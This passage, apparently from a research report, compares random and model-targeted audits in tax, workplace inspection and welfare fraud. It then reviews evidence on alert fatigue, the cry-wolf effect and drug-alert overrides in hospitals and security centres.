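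However, the simulation gave the predictive method a good start. Every method began with two years of entirely random audits, so the model had 600 random results when it first selected audits, and 1,200 a year later. An agency whose records contain only suspicious cases can't assume that its model will do as well.

Henderson and colleagues proposed the lottery in the fourth row. Every return has a known chance of selection, which is higher for risky returns, and the agency corrects for this by dividing each result by that chance. This removes the bias in principle, but a few unlikely selections can shift the whole estimate. When bias and spread are combined in the usual way, the typical error was about 31% for the lottery and 10% for the biased estimate in the second row. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the lottery for public agencies, because nothing guarantees that the bias of a model's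 estimate will stay small. An agency that wants only a good working guess might reasonably choose the method in the second row.

#### Pakistan's random audits

Random audits can also show the effects of an audit, as OSHA's randomised inspections did for injuries. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) used data from years in which Pakistan chose its income tax audits entirely at random. They trained models to predict how much tax an audit of each taxpayer would recover immediately, how it would affect the tax that person paid later, and how much it would cost. They then applied the models to later years, when officials had chosen some or all of the audits.

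The actual audits lost about $1,700 each after costs, while those the models would have chosen had an expected gain of about $2,800 each. For 2016, the first year after the random audits, Lacoste and Farooq's conference poster gives $0.21 raised for every dollar spent, compared with $3.59 under their method. The models' gains are predictions, since nobody has carried out the audits they chose. As the Senegal experiment showed, inspectors do not always follow a list as planned.

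Choosing audits by how much they would recover immediately did worse than choosing them by their effect on later payments. The poster suggests this may be because audits that uncover large sums seem to push people into the informal economy. An agency that trained its model only on the money recovered would miss this effect.

#### Large gains claimed without random audits

Battaglini and colleagues argue that a tax authority can improve its choice of returns to audit without auditing any at random. They studied sole proprietors in Italy, where the authority has five years to audit a return and audits about 2% of returns. They trained a model on about 162,000 audited returns and tested it on another 40,000.

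The most reliable result is about which audits to drop. The 10% of audits with the lowest predictions had found only 3.1% of the evasion. The authority had carried out these audits, so their results are known.

To estimate what better audits would find, Battaglini and colleagues replaced this 10% with returns that the authority did audit, but only in the fourth or fifth year, so their true results are also known. Choosing the returns with the highest predictions raised detected evasion by 39% and recovered tax by 29%. When each replacement had to come from the same income group as the audit it replaced, detected evasion rose by 18%.

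This assumes that the late audits would have found the same amounts if officials had done them earlier, and that officials did not use better information to choose them. Battaglini and colleagues offer some support. Tax returns do not change after filing, and among returns with similar predictions, early and late audits found similar amounts. Officials also told them that the selection criteria did not depend on a return's age.

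The 39% is harder to interpret as a gain in the authority's total revenue because it includes evasion that the authority found anyway a year or more later. Over the full five years, doing those audits earlier helps only if officials can fill the freed audit slots with other good cases, which would have to come from the 98% of returns that nobody audited. When Battaglini and colleagues let the model choose from those returns as well, the estimated gain rose to 83%, but they call this figure speculative because it relies on the model's own predictions. Auditing a modest random sample of the unaudited returns would test this figure directly.

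### Deterring people who expect a low score

An employer who knows that the inspectorate never visits firms like his has less reason to fix a dangerous machine. If inspectors visit 300 of the 9,350 unflagged workplaces at random each year, his chance of a visit rises from zero to 3.2% a year. If he weighs only money, that is enough to persuade him to fix the machine when the fine he expects if inspected is more than about 31 times what he saves each year by leaving it alone. Small random programmes therefore deter employers only if penalties are heavy or employers overestimate their chance of being caught.

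The argument also holds only if people have some idea of their score and know that random checks take place. In the Norwegian audits, most people whose deductions were accepted never knew that anyone had checked them. Such audits can't deter those people, although they still produce good data.

*Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general deterrence, the effect on everyone who might be audited, from specific deterrence, the effect on people after their own audit. Most of the evidence concerns specific deterrence. In Norway, taxpayers in the random group claimed about 2,100 kroner less in deductions the following year than similar taxpayers outside it. In the US, Beer and colleagues compared audited self-employed people with similar people whom the IRS did not audit. Face-to-face audits that began before the next tax return was due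 raised reported tax by 42% over two years. Postal audits at the same stage lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second, though later postal audits raised it. The IRS had selected these people by risk, so the matching may have missed some differences between the groups.

One possible reason for a fall is the "bomb-crater effect", seen in some laboratory experiments. People assume that a second audit is unlikely to follow the first. An agency that excludes recently inspected cases from its draw would make that assumption correct.

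The case for random checks of low-scoring people depends on general deterrence, and the best evidence on that is discouraging. Pakistan switched from random audits to a public rule for choosing whom to audit, so firms could work out that their chance of an audit had changed. Best found no sign that firms changed their behaviour in response to either the chance of an audit or an audit itself. Dawn's *And audits for all* also concludes that the random programme did little for compliance.

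This may have more to do with the audits than with random selection. The government recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax that auditors found, according to Best, so firms had little to fear from being caught. Farooq (2025) argues in *Tax Audits as Signals* that how the state enforces the law, and on whom, matters because taxpayers learn from an audit what the state is capable of. Random inspections that usually end in a fine could have a larger effect, but the Pakistani results are a reason not to count on deterrence when deciding whether a random programme is worth its cost.

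### Comparing welfare-fraud models with other ways of choosing

A random group also provides a benchmark for the score. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has said its model for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as random selection. That is close to the Norwegian result. But few welfare offices choose cases at random, so it is more useful to compare the model's selections with the cases caseworkers would have chosen.

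From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. In 2023 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *Wired* published an analysis of the model. It used 315 pieces of information about each person, and the city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. Being a woman, being young, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score. Outside experts consulted by the reporters thought the model performed poorly. The city had already suspended it after criticism from its own court of audit.

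High scores for young mothers could mean that they broke the rules more often, or that the young mothers investigated in the training data weren't typical of young mothers in general. Past investigations alone can't show which is true, but random checks could if the city drew enough people from each group to compare how often they broke the rules and how often the model wrongly flagged them.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected new welfare applications for closer investigation. It used only 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals, so the developers reweighted the training data. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that when the city piloted the model on real applications in 2023, it was Dutch nationals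 and women who were more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigation, and the city dropped it.

The pilot was worth running because it compared Smart Check with existing practice before the city relied on it. The model might have looked useful if the pilot had compared it only with random selection.

### How many checks to make at random

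The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of random checks, not their share of all checks. If inspectors find no breach in 300 random visits, the upper limit on the breach rate is 1% whether there are 10,000 workplaces or a million. Under US budget guidance from 2018, agencies were asked to estimate their rate of improper payments to within three percentage points. If every payment were simply right or wrong, about 1,070 random checks would be enough for a programme of any size.

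Random inspection suits large agencies better than small ones. An inspectorate with 200 visits a year might make 20 of them at random instead of visiting the last 20 places on its list. If 30% of those places had breaches, it would miss about six of the 90 breaches it would otherwise find. If the random visits found nothing that year, it could conclude only that the rate elsewhere was probably below 15%. Reaching 300 random visits would take 15 years, and many of the workplaces would have changed by then. Small agencies would do better to pool their random checks with others, or to run one large round every few years, as Norway did when it built its model.

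The draw also doesn't have to give every case the same chance. If the inspectorate suspects that most missed breaches are just below the threshold, it could make 200 of its 300 random visits among the 850 workplaces ranked just below the alerts and the other 100 among the remaining 8,500. If 30 of the 40 missed breaches are in the first group, it would find about seven of them, compared with about one in an even draw. Its estimate for the rest of the list would be less reliable, because each breach found there would stand for 85 workplaces.

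For a model that keeps learning, Henderson and colleagues' results suggest that choosing 10% of inspections at random is a reasonable starting point, but they tested this only on tax returns. An agency moving into a field where it has few records should start with a much larger random share and reduce it as results accumulate.

### Whether it is fair to inspect low-risk people

Random checks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, 300 random visits would raise the number of harmless workplaces inspected from 490 to about 789. In the IRS simulation, 53% of fully random audits found less than $200, compared with 37% of audits chosen by prediction. Henderson and colleagues treat this burden on compliant taxpayers as a reason to keep random audits to a minimum.

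Inspection by score burdens the same kinds of people year after year, including harmless people who resemble offenders. A lottery spreads the burden, and being picked by lot carries no suspicion. Pakistan's tax authority adopted random ballots in 2013 after taxpayers had gone to court over its confidential risk criteria, which they said were probably discriminatory. According to Dawn, it held the draws in front of taxpayers' representatives. People can check that a draw was honest much more easily than they can check a secret score.

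The fairness of a random check depends largely on what it involves. An hour's visit with an explanation that the workplace was drawn by lot is easier to defend than a line-by-line tax audit, and stopping someone's benefit because of a random draw would be indefensible. But a lighter check finds less, so an inspectorate that shortens its random visits will tend to underestimate how many breaches its tool misses. One solution is to make a short visit to every workplace drawn and then inspect a random few of them thoroughly, to estimate how many breaches the short visits miss.

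## Why people stop responding to alerts

Even a well-chosen threshold or ranked list finds real cases only if someone acts on it. Doctors and security analysts dismiss many alerts within a second or two, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue. That term covers several problems with different causes, and some of the dismissals are harmless.

### Defining alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to many alerts of little value. Dismissing an alert can be appropriate, so a doctor who skips a useless warning and acts on a useful one has responded appropriately both times.

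Researchers seldom define alert fatigue in a way that can be measured. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts sent to clinicians. Only one review gave a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts, which measures a possible cause of fatigue, not how clinicians responded. The other reviews mostly reported how many alerts appeared and what share clinicians overrode or accepted. Only three of the 22 reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

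Ray and colleagues propose detecting alert fatigue by looking for a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences such as workload. They call the proposal hypothetical, and nobody has tested it yet. It would be hard to apply in a hospital that has had alerts for ten years, because staff may have been fatigued before anyone started measuring. Someone also has to judge which responses were appropriate, usually by reading patients' records.

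The extra work can change the explanation for why people override alerts, though. In one study that Ray and colleagues discuss, doctors wrongly overrode drug interaction warnings more than any other type of alert, but they overrode some other types more often overall. If they had been tired of alerts in general, they would probably have overridden every type at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated how dangerous the interactions were, in which case explaining the danger more clearly might help more than showing fewer alerts.

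### Habituation, distrust, overload and good judgement

Four other things can look like alert fatigue to anyone who only counts dismissals.

| | What happens | What should bring responses back |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People notice a repeated signal less, whether or not it is right | A new look or sound, at least for a while |
| Cry-wolf effect | False alarms make people trust the alerts less | A larger share of real alerts |
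| Overload | People have no attention to spare | A quieter shift |
| Reasonable dismissal | People skip alerts that aren't worth acting on | Nothing, because no useful response has been lost |

Habituation, distrust and overload can each cause alert fatigue if they last and make people miss alerts that deserved a response. A nurse who ignores alerts on one frantic night is overloaded, but if every night is frantic and she gets used to ignoring them, she may have alert fatigue. Dismissing alerts for good reasons doesn't count as fatigue, however many are dismissed.

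Suppose a doctor gets 100 drug alerts a week. Ninety repeat a warning about a drug combination the patient has taken safely for years, and only 1 in 500 of those points to a real problem. The other ten concern new prescriptions, and 1 in 5 of those is real. Reading an alert properly takes a minute, and the doctor thinks catching a real problem is worth 50 minutes of her time. If she sets her threshold by comparing the two, she should read an alert only if the chance that it is real is above 1 in 50, or 2%.

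| Policy | Minutes spent | Real problems caught | Net value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 100 | 100 | 2.18 | +9 |
| Read only the ten new ones | 10 | 2 | +90 |
| Read none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a clinician gets 100 alerts and only ten are worth reading, she should ignore the other 90%. Suppose she reads those ten and catches two problems. If the hospital then adds 100 useless repeats, she should ignore 95% of her alerts. A manager who looks only at dismissals will think she is getting worse, even though she is still reading the same ten alerts and catching the same two problems.

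The policy depends on her telling repeats from new warnings at a glance. If they look alike and she mistakes three of the ten new ones for repeats, she will miss about 0.6 real problems a week without noticing.

### What junior doctors describe

Twenty junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals described doing all of these things in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026). All 20 were affected to some extent, but none was tired of every alert. Newton and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue is a matter of degree and varies with the type of alert, the time of day and the person.

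The doctors described three ways their handling of alerts differed from what the designers intended. Sometimes they didn't notice an alert because alerts had become "part of the furniture". At other times they recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading further. And sometimes they had to work hard to understand what an alert required them to do, which they found frustrating and tiring.

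Much like the doctor in the example above, they often saw closing familiar alerts quickly as an efficient way to deal with something they already knew, rather than as fatigue. But some alerts were hard to tell apart. One doctor said that allergy and drug interaction warnings often looked the same.

Interviewees described both habituation and distrust. One doctor said a change of colour made no difference once an alert had appeared 20 times in a day. Others said irrelevant alerts had made them suspicious of alerts in general. The number of alerts bothered them mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once.

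Staff also learned from each other how to respond to alerts. Watching colleagues click through alerts and complain about them made the alerts seem like a nuisance. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume someone else would deal with it. One doctor, however, was grateful for alerts about discharge medication, because he or she would be legally responsible for a mistake.

Newton and colleagues treat alert fatigue as a state of mind, whereas Ray and colleagues would measure it through behaviour. A doctor who struggles through every alert but gets each one right is fatigued by the first definition but not by the second. Behaviour is the better measure for an organisation that wants to know whether staff are missing real cases, but the organisation should also ask staff how much effort the alerts take. According to some interviews, that effort eventually led doctors to start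 dismissing alerts automatically.

The doctors described their own behaviour, and nobody checked their accounts against records of what they clicked. As far as Newton and colleagues know, the doctors' alerts came from fixed rules, such as lists of interacting drugs, not from AI. More accurate AI alerts might lead doctors to dismiss fewer alerts but accept more of them without enough thought, which is called automation bias.

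### Compliance and reliance

An alert system affects how people act even when it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when none does. A nurse complies by going to the bedside after a sepsis alert, and relies on the system by spending less time watching a patient because no alert has sounded. Meyer had found signs of this distinction in an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001).

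Whether to comply with an alert should depend on the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real. Whether to rely on the absence of an alert should depend on the negative predictive value, the share of cases without an alert that are harmless. For the inspectorate's tool in the earlier sections, these values are 24.6% and 99.6%, so an inspector could sensibly doubt every alert and still feel fairly safe about the workplaces without one.

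False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and missed cases only reliance. A lower threshold usually means more false alarms and fewer missed cases, so a perfectly rational operator would comply less and rely more.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in an experiment published in 2007. Their earlier report on it, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), describes the task. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 half-minute trials, and the student had to press a key as soon as it did. Some students had an alarm, and they knew in advance which kind of mistake it made, if any.

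| Alarm | Alarms raised | Share of alarms real | Failures the alarm missed | Response time to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm, same kind of trial) |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 56% | 0 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 100% | 32 | 0.37 s |

Misses had the effects the theory predicts. Students whose alarm missed most failures responded to its few alerts as fast as students with a perfect alarm. They had good reason not to trust its silence, and they watched the gauge more, which made their control of the target somewhat worse.

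False alarms hurt performance more than the theory predicts. Students whose alarm gave false alarms still responded to 93% of the true ones, but they took four times as long as students with a perfect alarm, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were even slower than students who had no alarm. Because their alarm never missed a failure, they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, yet they did worse at the joystick task even before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the students whose alarm missed failures (a difference that could be due to chance) and no more than 131 for the other two groups.

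Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole system, even when no alarm sounds. The students may instead have looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm quickly. That would make some sense when an alarm sounds in nine trials out of ten, but Dixon and colleagues doubt it because these students were slower to respond.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether compliance and reliance are independent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested this directly in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and a later review lists their experiment with Dixon's among those in which false alarms affected both. The same review counts the work of Wickens and Colcombe, who preferred a system prone to false alarms, as support for independence. It seems safe to say that false alarms reduce compliance,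 but whether they also make people distrust the absence of an alarm probably depends on the task.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to alarms after experiencing false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he warned volunteers that they would get an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and then warned them again. They showed less fear at the second warning, by measures such as heart rate. This is good evidence that a false alarm weakens the next one. But Breznitz measured fear in volunteers who could not act on the warning, and an inspector or analyst can check an alert without feeling afraid.

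Later experiments measured how people acted on warnings. In a laboratory study by Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the warnings were real, and much more slowly when only 25% were. For most of the sepsis and security alerts in the earlier sections, the share that is real is below 25%.

### Responding in proportion to reliability

Many people respond to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be real, a habit known as probability matching. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, while about 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

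The alarms also differed in colour and sound to suggest different levels of urgency. Bliss (1993) reports in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation the paper is based on, that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the share of correct decisions is as follows.

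| Share of alarms real | Respond to all | Respond in proportion | Respond to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

If 75% of alarms are true, someone who matches their response rate to that figure responds to three-quarters of the true alarms and three-quarters of the false ones. They make the right decision in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases, whereas responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time.

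Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real can be much more harmful when misses are worse than false alarms. Suppose catching a real case is worth nine wasted checks, and 25 of 100 alarms are real. Responding to all of them gains 25 × 9 − 75, or 150. Responding to a random quarter gains only 37.5 on average and misses about 19 real cases.

In these examples, matching falls between the best and worst policies, but it can be the worst of the three when an alert is of little use without another. Suppose a security team gets 200 alerts in 100 pairs, 20 of which come from attacks. Neither alert in a pair looks suspicious alone, so an analyst recognises an attack only by reading both. Reading an alert scores −1 and recognising an attack scores +12.

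| Policy | Alerts read | Attacks recognised | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 200 | 20 | +40 |
| Read one in five at random | 40 | 0.8 | −30 |
| Read none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One in five alerts is real, so an analyst who matches the share of alerts they read to the share that are real reads one in five. The chance of reading both alerts from the same attack is then 1 in 25. Because the benefit depends on reading both, the analyst does a fifth of the work for a twenty-fifth of the benefit, and the team would do better to switch the alerts off. Software that shows the two alerts together would remove the problem.

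Matching the response rate to the share of alerts that are true makes more sense if people have some evidence of their own. An analyst who reads only the most suspicious fifth of the alerts is ranking them, and may find most of the attacks. People in experiments may also be looking for a pattern in the alarms, which is reasonable outside the laboratory, where false alarms often have one.

### Giving people a way to check

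The cry-wolf effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 people in total, who did two or three tasks at once, including quality control with the help of an alarm. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was real before responding. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most students used one of two strategies, both of which meant ignoring many alarms. In the second experiment, people could look at the underlying data first, although this took time away from another task, and the cry-wolf effect (ignoring alarms because many are false) was much smaller. Making the check more laborious in the third experiment did not bring the effect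 back, but the extra workload of another task in the fourth changed the results.

Being able to check a product before repairing it can make an alarm worth attention, even if people trust the alarm no more than before. Suppose that repairing a faulty product gains 1 point, repairing a sound one loses 1 and checking loses 0.1. If 30% of alarms are real, repairing at every alarm loses 0.4 points per alarm on average, so people who can't check do better to ignore the alarms and gain nothing. If they can check at every alarm and repair only the faulty products, they gain an average of 0.2 points per alarm.

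Workload matters in this calculation because it increases the burden of each check. A nurse who has time to look into a weak alert when caring for one patient may not have time when caring for eight. If the burden of a check rises above 0.3, ignoring the alarms is again the best policy.

Earlier work by Bliss fits this account less well. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss reviewed his own studies and found that up to 52% of people responded to all alarms or to none when they couldn't check them, compared with up to 12% when they could. Responding to all or none is the better policy for people who can't check, but at most about half of them followed it. The review covered only alarms that were right 50% to 75% of the time.

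Manzey and colleagues varied the reliability of the alarms by changing how common faults were, so people with unreliable alarms also worked with fewer faults. The experiments therefore can't show whether people were responding to the unreliable alarms or to the rarity of faults. In practice, unreliable alarms and rare faults usually occur together.

### False alarms and security analysts

False alarms are most extreme in security work, but experiments with analysts are scarce. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) tested 51 people, mostly students with little security experience. Each participant reviewed 50 alerts about "impossible travel", in which someone logs in from two distant cities within a short time, and decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst. For one group 25 of the alerts were false, and for the other 48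 were.

| | 50% false alerts | 96% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alerts correctly dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were real | 75% | 17% |
| Average time | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

Bayes' rule explains the fall from 75% to 17% without any decline in judgement. If the first group had judged the second group's alerts as accurately as they judged their own, they would have escalated about 1.7 real alerts and 15 false ones. Only about 10% of the alerts they escalated would have been real, slightly worse than the second group's 17%.

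Roden's experiment does not establish that false alarms sharpen people's attention. The second group saw only two real alerts each, and he had designed one of them to be obvious. He also mistakenly put all 20 students from one class in the first group, while most of the volunteers, who took more time over the task, ended up in the second. He cites an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock with the opposite result, in which people overlooked malicious emails more often when such emails were rarer.

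More importantly for alert fatigue, participants had to judge every alert. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge alerts they have opened, but a tired analyst may never open them. Roden and Layman have since released the software and a set of alerts so that others can run larger experiments (*Cry Wolf*, 2020).

### Short experiments and experienced controllers

None of these experiments could have detected alert fatigue as Ray and colleagues define it. Dixon's 80 trials took 40 minutes and Roden's task took less than 20 on average, which is too short to establish a baseline and then observe a lasting fall in responses. A student who ignores most alarms from the start, after hearing that most are false, is adjusting to their reliability, wisely or not, rather than becoming less responsive over time.

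Short tasks also can't show whether people start responding to alerts again. If they stopped because of distrust, they should resume once they notice that the alerts have improved, but a habit of clicking through alerts may outlast the bad alerts that caused it. Some of the junior doctors had become more careful after making a mistake, but this didn't last.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate some effects and understate others. Students risk only a few points or euros, so they may ignore alarms that a nurse would check. But they face false alarms for only an hour and haven't spent years watching colleagues dismiss them. Real cases are also much more common in their tasks than at work. Even the least reliable alarms in Manzey and colleagues' experiments were right 10% of the time, while the sepsis model at Tufts was right about 4% of the time when each prediction was counted separately.

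In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied how experienced air traffic controllers responded to alerts, using records of about 500 alerts from five US control centres. The alerts warned that two aircraft might come too close, and nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more of the real ones or responded to them more slowly. In many cases, controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

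This is what a sensible response to false alarms would look like, and it is evidence against the idea that frequent false alarms must make people careless. But the controllers had several advantages. They were already watching the aircraft on their screens, so they could check an alert almost immediately, as could the participants in Manzey and colleagues' later experiments. An alert about two aircraft passing close together is also easy to understand, even when it is unnecessary. And about half of the controllers' alerts were real, a far larger share than for the sepsis model at Tufts.

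## Alert fatigue measured in hospitals and security centres

Hospital prescribing software usually records each alert and what the prescriber did next, often over several years. These records cover far longer periods than the laboratory experiments and come from people doing their ordinary work. Most published figures concern drug alerts, which warn that a prescription may be dangerous. The prescriber can change the prescription or override the alert. Researchers often treat a high override rate, meaning a high share of alerts overridden, as a sign of alert fatigue.

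### How often doctors override drug alerts

Doctors override about 90% of alerts about interactions between two drugs, according to *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a meta-analysis of 16 articles. The margin of error for this average is 85% to 95%, but results varied between articles far more than chance can explain, so the rate at any one hospital could be well above or below 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies, gives a lower average of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

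Doctors also override most alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations. Over two years at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. More than 40% of these alerts warned against giving a patient two blood thinners at once. At a hospital in Boston, such alerts often appeared because a doctor was switching blood thinners and the software still counted the old one as active. If that was also common in Leuven, many of the overrides were correct.

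### Judging whether an override was correct

An override rate doesn't show how many real problems doctors missed. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. At those rates, if doctors override 80 of 100 alerts, anywhere from about three to more than 70 of the overrides could be wrong.

To tell whether an override was appropriate, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review the patient's records. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts that they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Two studies that both covered alerts from 2009 to 2011 put the share at 12% and 68%.

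Some of this variation must come from differences in the alerts, but the studies also used their own criteria for judging overrides. Doctors most often justified an override with "will monitor". Reviewers who accept that reason will approve many more overrides than reviewers who look for evidence that the doctor did monitor the patient.

One study in the review covered several types of alert in six intensive care units in Boston. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

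| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2% |

Doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts almost equally often, but their overrides of dose alerts were wrong more than four times as often. They very rarely overrode alerts about older patients, but were also usually wrong when they did. A hospital that used override rates to look for fatigue would start with the kidney alerts, which doctors were mostly right to override. The estimates are rough because the reviewers examined only selected kinds of alert within each type, and only 41 overrides of dose alerts and 21 of alerts about older patients.

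All five studies in the review that looked for harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the Boston units, the odds of harm were about six times as high as after appropriate ones. However, the reviewers were certain that the drug had caused the harm in only four of the 56 cases they recorded.

Even doctors who override many alerts are often right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug interaction alerts in American primary care, examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate.

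Making overrides laborious is another way to test whether doctors dismiss alerts without thinking. At a hospital described in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to phone or visit a pharmacist, hear why the two drugs were contraindicated and get a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. They can't have overlooked the alerts they overrode, though they may sometimes have been wrong to override them.

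Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept an alert that they should have overridden. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviews 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 (85%) of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant. A hospital that tried to lower its override rate might lead doctors to accept more irrelevant alerts.

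### More alerts, repeated alerts and time

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts, that they have too much information to sort through and that they gradually get used to an alert. The data covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, they received about 1.3 million reminders of care that was due, such as a vaccination or a cancer test, and 326,000 drug alerts.

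The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (in relative terms, so 20% would become 14%). It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, which are reminders the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

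Ancker and colleagues therefore favour information overload as the explanation and suggest cutting repeated reminders. But overriding reminders could also lead to more of them. A reminder normally goes away if a doctor accepts it and gives the vaccine, but it may come back at the next visit if she overrides it. Clinicians who override a lot will then see more repeats and more reminders per visit, even if neither affects how they respond. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared clinicians with each other, but a trial that silenced repeats for a random half of clinicians could.

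Clinicians did not appear to become less responsive to new reminders over time. Ancker and colleagues could follow six reminders from their launch, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Late in the season, many patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. But clinicians were already getting about three reminders per visit, so some may have stopped reading them before these six appeared.

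Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses did fall. Doctors initially responded to about 50% of alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial, but 36 weeks later they responded to about 35%. This fits the definition of alert fatigue as a lasting decline better than an override rate does, although the doctors may have run out of suitable patients.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the New York drug alerts, so the data could hardly have shown a decline in acceptance. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely as doctors to accept an alert, but they still accepted only 0.9%.

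### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or breathing looks abnormal. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 31 days in five intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, at a San Francisco hospital (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

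Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms. The software kept failing to detect this patient's heartbeat, which was faint in most of the monitor's leads but clear enough in another. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others must have been false.

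A true alarm often needed no action either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device was already correcting the problem. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Alarm counts differ widely between hospitals. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alarms per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, and 771 in one of its units. Drew and colleagues did not record how nurses responded, so their study can't show how many real alarms nurses missed.

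### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

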